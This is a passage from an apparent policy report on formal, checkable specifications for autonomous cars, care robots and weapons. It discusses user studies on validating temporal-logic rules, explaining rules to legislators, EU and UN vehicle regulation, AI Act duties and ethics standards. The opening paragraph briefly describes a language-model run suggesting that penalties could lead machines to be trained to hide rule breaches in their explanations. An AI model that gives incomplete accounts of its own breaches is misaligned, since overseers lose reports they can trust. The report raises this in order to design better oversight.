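This was one small run with a language model, and the figures for a car or a care robot could be quite different. But regulators could easily create the same pressure by fining manufacturers whenever a machine disclosed a breach in its explanation. Manufacturers would then have an incentive to train machines not to disclose breaches. Penalties should therefore depend on what the machine did, as shown by sensor data and other records that training cannot alter.

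Explanations can still help an auditor decide what to test. If a car reports that it braked for a pedestrian at the kerb, the auditor can remove the pedestrian from the recorded scene and rerun the software. If the car brakes just as hard, the pedestrian was not the reason.

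## Explaining a formal specification to legislators

An auditor can test an explanation by rerunning the software, but a legislator usually has to rely on what other people present. Legislators need to know what a rule would make a machine do, because they decide whether that is acceptable, but they do not need to read temporal logic. Their decision is a form of validation, and experiments suggest that people do this badly when they see only the rule.

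### Why a translation into English is not enough

The obvious solution is to translate the formula into English. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether that helps. Its title stands for signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and position.

The researchers recruited 62 adults, of whom 13 were familiar with formal methods. Each judged 30 puzzles based on capture the flag, in which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players. A specification restricted the routes the robot could take. Participants chose one of three answers: every permitted route wins, no route can meet the specification, or some permitted route loses.

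Participants answered 45 per cent of the puzzles correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In half the puzzles, every permitted route won, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50 per cent.

The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, although the correlation was weak (0.28). They were also very confident, whether or not they were right.

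Participants were usually right when every permitted route led to a win, but they usually approved specifications that allowed a loss as well. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people found one winning route and stopped looking. A committee could make the same mistake by approving a rule after imagining a single case in which it works.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to prevent this by making people work through examples. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before they could approve a specification, or one losing route before they could reject it. They scored 66 and 67 per cent, against 62 per cent for a group that drew nothing. The difference was not significant, though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. Participants in this experiment chose between only two answers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

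In the group whose drawings nobody checked, people who wrongly approved a specification were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected one. People could apply a rule correctly to an example and still miss what else it allowed.

Judging a single example seems to be easier. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers who already knew temporal logic whether particular runs satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though one group still struggled with runs that broke the formula. The comparison is loose, because the participants in *Little Tricky Logic* had training and only two answers to choose from.

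Nobody should expect legislators to write the formulas. Greenman and colleagues found that even trained participants made many errors when translating English into temporal logic. *Right or Wrong* (2024) reports that novices' attempts were correct 37 per cent of the time in relational logic, which has no operators for time, and less often in temporal logic. The novices' temporal formulas were often too permissive.

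Halder and colleagues acknowledge the doubts these user studies raise, but point out that in engineering practice, either experts write the specifications or software derives them from data. That solves the problem of writing a rule, but lawmakers still have to approve it, and the experts in the first experiment could not reliably tell when they had misjudged a rule.

### Controlled English

English can still help if the drafter uses it carefully. Controlled English is limited to a few sentence patterns, each with a single formal meaning. R3', the repaired rule about falls for the care robot ALMI, could read:

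> When a person falls, the robot must call for help within four minutes, unless the person responds but does not agree to a call. In that case, the robot must not call for one minute. After that minute, it may call but does not have to.

The last sentence has no counterpart in the formal rule, but without it many readers would probably assume that the robot calls as soon as the minute is over. Hurley and colleagues left English translations out of their experiment because earlier studies had found that people who read logic in English apply the shortcuts of everyday language. Drafters should therefore write down what a rule leaves open as well as what it requires.

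*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes two further aids for readers who do not know logic. A language model explains which part of the original requirement each part of the formula represents, and another tool draws the formula as a timeline. A timeline of R3' after a refusal would show one minute marked "no call" followed by a blank, which might prompt a legislator to ask what happens next.

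### A counterexample told as a story

Kleijwegt and colleagues print a counterexample as a model checker reports it: "DetectUserFallen, emergencyLevel.E1, emergencyLevel.E1, tock, ..., tock". As a story, it could read:

A user falls, and the robot rates the emergency as level 1. One rule requires it to call for help within two minutes. Another forbids it from calling during those two minutes when the level is this low, so the robot will break one of the rules whether or not it calls.

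*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023) found that automotive engineers at Bosch were more comfortable with explained counterexamples than with raw output, but this does not show that they understood more. The small experiment by Kleijwegt and colleagues is better evidence of understanding, because people repaired more rules with explanations than without, and the average repair time fell by 63 per cent.

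The people who tested the SLEEC tools could write rules and, when given an explanation, resolve conflicts. But Kolyakov and colleagues report that the testers forgot to define events, used the wrong data types and mistyped names. The early version of the tools did not flag these errors, so the testers had to guess what was wrong.

Users also received far too much information. One report of a conflict in ALMI's rules listed 15 readings when users needed only three, and the newer version showed just those three. A story for legislators should be as selective, but it should also indicate how often the case is likely to occur, because a vivid story can make a rare event seem common.

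### A table of chosen cases

Suppose a draft rule forbids a self-driving car to cross a solid white line unless the vehicle ahead is stationary and the oncoming lane is clear. A table can show what that means in practice:

| Case | Under the draft rule |
|---|---|
| A van has broken down and the oncoming lane is clear | The car may cross |
| A van has broken down and a bus is coming | The car must not cross |
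| A road sweeper is moving at walking pace and the oncoming lane is clear | The car must not cross |
| Vehicles are queuing at a red light and the oncoming lane is clear | The car may cross |

The last row shows a mistake in the draft rule, which would let the car drive past a queue at traffic lights. Someone who pictured only the broken-down van might well approve the rule.

The most useful cases are those where two plausible versions of a rule give different results. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that searches for such cases and asks a user to accept or reject each one, so the user never has to read a formula. In its example, one candidate rule requires a delivery at some point after every pickup. The software shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. That run satisfies the candidate rule, but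 the user rejects it, so the software discards the rule.

The choice of cases can also hide a problem, so the rule's opponents and people the machine will affect should choose some of them.

### A "what would it do if" simulation

With a simulation, legislators can ask questions that the author of a table did not anticipate. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system of this kind for a simulated self-driving car. Users choose from menus how a scene begins and ends and what happens in between. For example, they can ask to see the car start in lane 1 behind another vehicle and finish in lane 4. The system translates the request into temporal logic and finds matching video clips.

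The researchers tested it on 40 members of the public and excluded two who finished unusually fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions by matching requests with clips or descriptions. About 90 per cent were right on four of the six. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on what happened in between.

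This shows that lay people can learn to ask precise questions about a machine's behaviour, but not that they can judge whether the machine is safe. The clips come from a library of recorded runs, so the car might still do what the user asked about even if a search finds nothing. Participants wanted to see emergency vehicles and obstacles on the road, which the menus did not offer.

A version for ALMI could let a committee member choose "user falls", "user refuses help" and "smoke alarm one minute later". If no recording of that case exists, it should run the case. It should also show whether the result comes from the robot's own software or from a simplified model.

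### A briefing note on a failed check

That combination of events is the conflict between ALMI's original rules on fires and falls, R2 and R3. A parliamentary committee could receive it in this form:

A specific case can show legislators how two rules in a formal specification conflict. Suppose a care robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but must not call for four minutes after a person falls and does not agree to a call. Mr Lewis falls in his kitchen at 10:00 and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm sounds at 10:01. The fire rule requires a call by 10:03, but the refusal rule forbids one until 10:04. The robot has to break one of the rules, and because neither has priority, the manufacturer's programmers would decide which unless legislators do. The conflict arises whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes after such a fall, and sometimes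 when it sounds shortly before. Legislators could let the alarm override the refusal, but the robot would then also call after a false alarm, such as one caused by burnt toast. They could have a refusal block calls for only one minute, which would resolve Mr Lewis's case but weaken every refusal, and a conflict could still arise if the alarm sounded first. Or they could let the refusal stand for four minutes, in which case the call would come about a minute late, a delay that could endanger Mr Lewis and his neighbours. Legislators should also be told that software compared only the written rules, and that nobody has tested whether the robot recognises alarms and refusals reliably or estimated how often the two coincide.

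The note offers three options because Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is right, since people tend to approve a specification when shown only one. It does not ask whether safety matters more than autonomy, because an answer of "autonomy" would not tell the drafter how many minutes to specify. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict as a trade-off between avoiding harm and respecting a user's autonomy and privacy, which is a fair description of what is at stake.

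The note is invented. None of the studies above tested legislators, and none describes a legislature that has used a formal specification to make law, although such a case may exist.

### "Careful and competent" in six workshops

The British government has studied how the public understands a legal standard for self-driving vehicles, though the standard is not a formal specification. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops about "careful and competent" driving, with 84 participants. The workshops were held in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers meeting separately.

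Participants described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space and staying calm. They did not naturally think of it in terms of casualty statistics, and most knew little about collision rates. Many found the phrase ambiguous, although it is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. One driver complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". Some participants in one workshop thought it should describe the top 5 per cent of drivers, while another put the figure at half.

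A specification should therefore start with what the vehicle does in situations people recognise, and present casualty figures as separate evidence. Participants also wanted video of difficult situations, from simulations or real roads.

Descriptions of behaviour can still conflict. The non-drivers from the Acle area listed both following the Highway Code with "no deviation" and obeying the law "unless avoiding an accident". If they saw a case in which the car could avoid a child only by crossing a solid line, they would have to choose between the two.

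The share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. During the workshops, they questioned an expert, discussed scenarios and saw a graph that placed the standard above the average driver. The researchers report that people accepted the phrase only once they understood that it meant better than average.

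The wording of the standard had not changed, so the explanation and discussion probably caused much of the difference, though there was no control group. This should worry anyone who writes explanations for legislators. The Act does not place careful and competent drivers on a graph, and the research report describes the standard as higher than average in one place and as that of "the very best drivers" in another. If the graph set the standard higher than a court would, some participants approved of something that the law does not require.

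### When a proof lends false authority

A simplified explanation of a proof carries the same risk, and the word "proof" can make it worse. Consider two descriptions of the same result:

- "Mathematicians have proved that this robot always calls for help after a fall."
- "In a model of the robot's design, it calls for help within four minutes of every fall it detects, unless the user refuses."

A legislator who heard only the first might see no need for further safeguards, even if the robot missed many falls in the dark.

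Some evidence suggests that people would give such a claim too much weight. Of the 84 workshop participants, 35 chose independent certification or audits as the evidence they would trust most, and only six chose clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk. One non-driver would have trusted any government communication about safety, assuming that somebody had done all the testing. Explanations can also make people too confident. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of explainable AI, which found that people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

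If legislators were not shown the formal work, they would have to rely on the manufacturer's general assurances. A published specification at least lets a critic look for a counterexample. But the explanation given to legislators should come with its own checks.

The assumptions should appear next to the claim that depends on them, in equally plain language and with any test results. "The robot detected 80 per cent of staged falls in the dark" is more useful to a committee than "subject to sensor performance".

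To check whether a formula matches its explanation, someone who has not seen the original wording can translate the formula back into English. A translator who saw only R3's "not humanAssents", for instance, might write that the ban also covers an unconscious person, and a carer would notice the fault immediately. People also seem to be better at translating in this direction, since Greenman and colleagues' participants generally did well at turning formulas into English. The same language model should not translate in both directions, because it could repeat its own misreading.

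Legislators also need a list of the cases the model does not cover. De Sanctis and colleagues asked the experts who reviewed their rehabilitation robot's rules whether any were missing. It is worth asking carers and users too. For ALMI, they might mention a visitor who falls, a user who agrees to a call and then changes their mind, or a phone line that is down. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether lawyers and compliance officers are better than others at finding cases that meet a rule but defeat its purpose. If they are, a committee's own legal staff could do much of this work.

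The explanation also needs a test. Before a committee votes, its staff could give the note to a few people who did not help write it and ask them what the robot would do in five new cases. At least two should be cases where the rule leads to a bad result, since people tend to miss those.

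## Giving a checkable specification legal force

A committee that has understood a rule and voted for it still has to decide where in the law to put it. That choice determines who can change the rule later, who checks compliance, and what a manufacturer loses by breaking it.

| Route | Who writes it | Who checks it | How fast it can change | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the German rule on human life | The legislature | Courts and enforcement authorities | Usually years | The penalty in the statute, and possibly damages |
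| Guidance a minister must consider, such as the British safety principles | The minister, with Parliament's approval | The minister's officials | A year or more | It counts against the vehicle, which may lose its authorisation |
| Technical standard that gives a presumption of compliance | Standards bodies, at a government's request | The maker, or an outside assessor for some products | Often three years for a new standard | Nothing directly, but the maker must prove compliance another way |
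| Type approval | A UN forum, or the European Commission with national experts | An approval authority and its test laboratories | A year or two for an amendment | No approval, or a recall; in the EU, fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
| Safety case | The manufacturer | The approval authority, through audits and spot checks | With each software release | The maker must correct the fault, and may lose its approval |

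A specification can gain legal force through several routes at once. For the care robot's one-minute rule, a statute could forbid a robot to override a responsive adult's refusal of help except as regulations allow. Regulations could set the one-minute period and the exception for fires. A technical standard could define the notation and the meaning of "unless", and the manufacturer's safety case could contain the proof and the results of the staged falls. Parliament would then make the moral decision in words it can debate, and a minister could change the one-minute period without a new Act.

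The law also has to settle which version prevails if the words and the formula disagree, as they did in the printed definition of unnecessary braking. The regulator could use the formula to decide whether to approve a vehicle, and the words to decide whether the vehicle keeps its approval. A manufacturer that relied on a faulty formula would not be fined, but would have to correct its vehicles once the regulator had corrected the formula.

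### What European type approval already calculates

Some law already gives checkable specifications legal force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that work in a set area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The European Commission has since amended it, and the figures here are from the original text.

One rule covers vehicles that cut in. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is more than:

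T = v/(2b) + r + s/2

- v is the closing speed in metres per second.
- b is the braking the vehicle must manage, normally 6 m/s².
- r is the time it takes to start braking, 0.1 seconds.
- s is the time the brakes take to reach full force, normally 0.3 seconds.

The vehicle loses r seconds before it brakes and roughly half of s while the brakes build up. It then closes another v²/(2b) metres of the gap while braking reduces the closing speed to zero, and that distance accounts for v/(2b) seconds of the time to collision.

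If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, b falls to 2.4 m/s² and s to 0.12 seconds, because hard braking would throw them over. That changes the result a great deal:

| Closing speed | Must avoid a collision if the gap exceeds | The same, with standing passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.9 m | 15.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 27.3 m | 60.5 m |

The lower braking figure applies only when another vehicle cuts in. For a pedestrian or cyclist, even a bus full of standing passengers must brake at 6 m/s², so at a closing speed of 30 km/h it has to avoid a cyclist who moves in more than 7.1 metres ahead. Passengers may therefore have to risk a fall to save a cyclist, but not to prevent a collision with a car. The list of braking parameters thus contains an ethical decision about how to share risk between people, although it is not labelled as one.

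Other parts of the regulation are explicitly ethical. It repeats the German ban on weighting people by personal characteristics, and it forbids a vehicle to rank the lives of people outside it below those of its passengers. Testers could check the second rule by giving the software a choice of two paths, one dangerous to a passenger and the other to a pedestrian, and varying the risks. A vehicle that imposes a 3 per cent risk of death on the pedestrian to spare its passenger a 1 per cent risk has broken the rule.

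The regulation's requirements for records are weaker. It requires timestamps accurate only to within a second, but the cut-in rule depends on differences of tenths of a second. The log must show when an emergency manoeuvre began, but it need not record the gap to the other vehicle. An inspector can therefore check the rule on a test track but not from the log of a near miss on the road.

The parameters are also not strictly binding, because a manufacturer may use its own if it documents them and shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The suggested target for market introduction, given in a footnote, is one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this target. A thousand vehicles driving 12 hours a day would need nearly seven years, so no authority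 can check the target before approval.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is an optional template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt or adapt.

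UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the binding regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, will take longer. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

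Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the duties in the draft of the global template, which shares its technical content with the binding regulation:

- The manufacturer runs an audited safety management system, from development until after vehicles are on the road.
- It shows that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible.
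- It submits a safety case.
- It monitors its vehicles in use and reports significant occurrences to the authorities.
- Each vehicle records safety-relevant data.

An inspector can check whether a manufacturer has made its reports and whether the recorder works, but driving behaviour is harder to check. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft template provides that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no quantitative performance limits. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

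The overall benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text for the official guidance, under which manufacturers should explain how they apply this concept and no single approach is presumed better. One manufacturer could use crash statistics for a selected group of drivers, and another a simulated driver with a fixed reaction time. They might reach different conclusions about the same vehicle.

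There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. The European formula covers a van that has already cut in, but a competent driver often notices the van drifting and slows down before it does. Nobody has agreed on numbers for most situations like this, and setting one too early could rule out a better design. However, the result depends heavily on the skill of whoever reviews the safety case.

Formal specifications can still enter regulation through the safety case. Authorities may ask for demonstrations and further tests, so they could ask a manufacturer to support each claim about behaviour with a rule that has a trigger, a limit and exceptions. For example, the claim "the vehicle keeps a safe distance" would come with a formula, its parameters and the test results. If several authorities asked for the same format, they could compare manufacturers and later turn the best rules into common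 requirements.

The amount of data to record is already in dispute. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive retention would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. This is a fair objection to storing continuous video, but a much weaker one to storing the few readings on which a rule and its exceptions depend.

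### Objective tests in the United States and detailed rules in China

American law leaves less room for a safety case. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley points out. A European official can question a vague argument before a vehicle goes on sale, but American manufacturers apply the standard themselves, so the test should produce the same result whoever runs it.

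The road safety agency NHTSA is working on such tests. Its planned rulemaking (RIN 2127-AM99) would first ask for comments on how to assess automated driving. The agency then expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them in objective, practicable and repeatable ways. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

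NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on how to define and assess safety objectively. Nearly six years later, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) announced that work on performance requirements had begun. This is the most explicit official commitment to checkable behaviour so far, but there are no finished requirements to check against yet. Officials hope to complete them before the president's term ends in January 2029.

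In the meantime, NHTSA can act faster through exemptions. A manufacturer can apply for one if its vehicle does not meet the existing standards, for example because it has no brake pedal. NHTSA used to fix any conditions for the life of the vehicle. It now issues operational authorisations that it can revise as the software improves or problems appear. A condition such as "stay out of freeway work zones" would work well as a formal rule, because the agency could lift it once the vehicle had passed a test.

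China issued its own rules in August 2026. Its representative had told the UN working party in January that the national regulation was based on the draft global text and added more detailed provisions. Chinese traffic law already tends to use numerical limits, such as the 50-metre gap that most drivers failed to keep in congested traffic.

### The EU AI Act and its unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act covers many other autonomous systems but largely excludes vehicles that need type approval. A rehabilitation robot that infers from a patient's voice or face that they are "particularly distressed" would probably count as high-risk, because the Act puts emotion recognition in that category.

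The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For instance, accuracy must be "appropriate", and people must be able to oversee the system effectively. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply the detail. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume its system meets the corresponding requirement. The standards are late, which is one reason legislators postponed the requirements. The requirements now apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and emotion recognition, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

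A few provisions are precise enough to check without a standard. Companies must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. In the form used for the care robot, this rule could be written as "when ActOnMatch then …", with a log entry for each confirmation. An auditor could then find every action taken with fewer than two confirmations, but could not tell from the log whether the second person had examined the match before confirming it.

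Most of the other duties concern how a company works, such as how it manages risks, documents data and arranges oversight. Standards will probably make compliance with these duties easier to audit, but even a complete risk file does not show how a robot behaves, for example when a patient refuses lunch.

### Certification in layers

None of these laws sets out how to divide a complex machine into parts that need different evidence. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a division into three layers. The right-hand column below adds forms of evidence that a regulator could ask for.

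| Layer | What it does | Example in a car | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds to the surroundings through low-level control | Keeps the car in its lane | Established engineering tests |
| Rules | Applies explicit requirements | Stops at a red light | Formal verification and runtime monitoring |
| Principles | Guides behaviour when rules conflict or none applies | Decides whether to cross a line to avoid a crash | Proof that the program follows its ranking, and agreed scenarios |

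The layers resemble the qualifications people need for skilled work. A pilot needs good reflexes, knowledge of the rules of the air and sound judgement, and examiners test each in a different way. When software takes over the judgement, a regulator that used to license the pilot has to assess it as part of the machine.

Regulators have to do more than approve a finished product. Somebody has to rank the principles and turn the rules into properties that a tool can verify. Fisher and colleagues also argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as well as what it did.

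Researchers wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for tools to check. This is now possible for selected rules. Research teams have formalised parts of German and Chinese traffic law and run monitors on real recordings, and the SLEEC tools have found conflicts in hundreds of care and transport rules. But experts did most of that work by hand, and nobody has yet converted a complete standard for an autonomous system.

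The framework is also hard to apply to learned software, because a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering has no separate rules layer to verify.

### Ethical standards without ethical content

Two published standards deal directly with ethics, but neither specifies how a machine should behave. Under BS 8611, a British guide for robots first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, designers should carry out an ethical risk assessment. They identify ethical hazards, such as deceiving users, invading their privacy or making them too dependent on the robot. They then judge how serious each hazard is and reduce it, much as engineers already do with physical hazards such as trapped fingers and electric shocks.

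IEEE 7000, an international standard from 2021, describes a process for the whole design project. The team studies how people will use the system, asks those affected which values are at stake, and ranks these values. It then turns the values into requirements, designs the system to meet them, and records which value each requirement comes from. A company can claim to conform to IEEE 7000, whereas BS 8611 offers only guidance.

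A standard's drafters have good reasons to prescribe a process. The same standard may apply to a toy, a hospital robot and a recruitment program, and few useful rules would suit all three. The drafters also come from many countries and have no mandate to settle moral disputes for the public. They can more easily agree that a company should ask patients about privacy than agree on what the patients should answer.

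Two companies can follow the process faithfully and still build robots that behave in opposite ways. One robot may let a responsive user refuse help for an hour, while the other may call for help immediately. An auditor can confirm that both companies consulted users and recorded their reasons, but the standard gives no basis for failing either robot. The standard can also reward a company for good paperwork.

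A regulator can use the process to produce the missing content. IEEE 7000 already requires a link from each value to a requirement, and the regulator could demand that the requirement be checkable wherever possible. For the care robot, the record would link autonomy to spoken assent, and spoken assent to the one-minute rule and its test. If several manufacturers made similar choices and users accepted them, the regulator would have good grounds for making the rule compulsory.

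### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action are the hardest case, because the rules are disputed and outsiders can rarely check compliance. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to have experts draft international rules within two years, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

A specification would have to cover two principles already in the laws of war. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

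A drafter can write part of the principle of distinction as a rule. For example, the rule could allow a weapon to attack only inside a marked area, before a set time, and when its software is at least 99 per cent confident that the target is a tank. A log can show whether each condition held. The Red Cross has proposed treaty limits on targets, area and duration, which are well suited to being written as rules of this kind.

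The rule does not guarantee a low share of mistakes. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for tanks. In an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 lorries, it would flag about 10 of each, so roughly half its targets would be civilian. If there were only 20 lorries, nearly all its targets would be tanks. The test result therefore cannot predict the share of mistakes without an estimate of who and what is in the area. Some protected people, such as soldiers trying to surrender, are also very hard to recognise.

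Proportionality is harder to specify because it compares things that have no common unit. A drafter could write H ≤ k × A, where H is expected civilian harm, A is military advantage and k is the harm permitted per unit of advantage, but no law sets a value for k. The advantage also depends on the rest of the operation. Destroying a bridge may give a large advantage before an enemy column crosses it and almost none an hour later, and the weapon may lack the information to distinguish the two cases.

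A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths would be checkable, but it would differ from the legal rule. An attack expected to kill one civilian would be within a limit of five but still unlawful if it achieved almost nothing. A specification can instead require a commander to record the expected military advantage and the most civilian harm it could justify. The weapon would abort if its own estimate of civilian harm exceeded that maximum or if the authorisation was more than, say, 30 minutes old. A person would still weigh the harm against the advantage, and the record would show who did so. Arkin's governor, by contrast, was designed to apply the constraints itself.

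DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV in 2024 to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons. Commanders could use the scores to restrict a weapon to easy scenarios, such as strikes on ships far from civilian traffic. The scores would help less if civilians arrived after launch. A benchmark also needs reference answers, and experienced officers and lawyers may disagree about what those are for proportionality.

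Even a precise rule would have no outside inspector to check compliance. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, but they conduct these reviews themselves and seldom publish the results. No army will hand its targeting software to an enemy, and a programmer could remove a limit minutes after an inspection. Checkable rules can help a government control its own forces and investigate its own mistakes. A ban on an observable type of weapon would probably give enemies more assurance than a limit hidden in software.

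### Who has authority to choose the rules

Outsiders can usually inspect civilian systems, but there is still the question of who should have the authority to set their rules. In Germany, parliament enacted the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. For EU type approval, the Commission adopted almost the same ban in an implementing regulation, after a favourable opinion from its Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. Most people would probably agree with the rule, but a technical committee is an odd place to decide whose life may count for less in a crash.

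Because voting on every braking parameter would be impractical, a legislature can make only the choices that set one person's interests against another's, such as whether standing passengers should risk a fall to save a cyclist, and delegate the rest. A formal specification makes this division easier because it shows which parameters move risk from one group to another.

Mutual recognition adds a difficulty, because a country may have to accept a vehicle based on a safety case that another country's officials judged. Switzerland's representative asked whether the UN regulation's provisions on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities in countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. Publishing the rules in the safety case, without the trade secrets, would let the receiving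 country see what it had accepted.

### Firms that build to the letter

A manufacturer can work out from a precise rule the minimum it must do to comply. The European regulation requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, a walking pace. A child chasing a ball may run at twice that speed. A company could tune its software to pass the test, and the software could still do badly with running children. Volkswagen went further by programming its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them.

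The same regulation contains a general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and a child running into the road is foreseeable. A precise rule should therefore set a minimum under a broader duty, not replace it. Testers can also publish a range of speeds, such as 3 to 15 km/h, and choose from it at random on the day of the test. A manufacturer whose vehicle handles the whole range can still be certain of passing, which is what Morrison wants, but it gains nothing by preparing for a single speed. Monitoring after sale would reveal a vehicle that drives better in tests than on the road.

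### Capture by those who write the standards

Drafting a technical standard takes years of meetings. Companies can pay experts to attend, but charities for disabled people and pedestrians usually can't afford to. The standard can therefore favour industry even if everyone involved is honest, because the people drafting it know more about their own costs than about the risks to others.

Formal rules make this problem worse in one respect. A lobbyist can change a single parameter instead of weakening a whole principle. For example, a shorter assumed reaction time halved the gap required by the safe-distance formula, and few legislators would notice such a change in an annex. But a critic who does notice can calculate the effect exactly, which is impossible with a phrase like "safe margins".

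Giving a specification legal force works only if critics can read its rules. Companies and citizens often have to pay to read standards, even those the law relies on. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified access to the harmonised toy safety standards at issue. Governments should apply the same principle to ethical specifications and require a published source for each number in them. They should also pay the expenses of people who represent the public.

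### Countries that differ and rules that age

Some national differences can be handled by changing parameters. Two countries can use the same safe-distance formula with different reaction times, and a car can load the right values at the border and record which set it used. The UN guidance would let manufacturers take account of national conditions when they define a competent driver.

Other differences concern the structure of a rule. Fisher and colleagues noted that German law at the time did not let drivers break a speed limit even to save a life, because speeding endangers others. Another country might want an exception. Manufacturers can support both versions but must verify each one separately. International rules should therefore standardise the notation and tests first, and require common content only where countries agree.

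Rules also need updating as technology changes. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the motoring federation FIA, calls the UN texts the beginning of a framework that will need continued refinement. The forum can make some of these updates faster through guidance than through binding rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance that experts were already revising before the binding regulation took effect. Guidance can keep up with technology, but officials can also use it to change a rule's meaning with little public attention.

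A review date for each parameter would be safer. If the law uses a figure of 0.3 seconds for brakes to reach full force, the regulator should have to confirm or replace that figure every few years. Each change then needs a new version number and a new search for conflicts. The European regulation already requires the record of each event to include the software version in use, and it could require the version of the rules as well.
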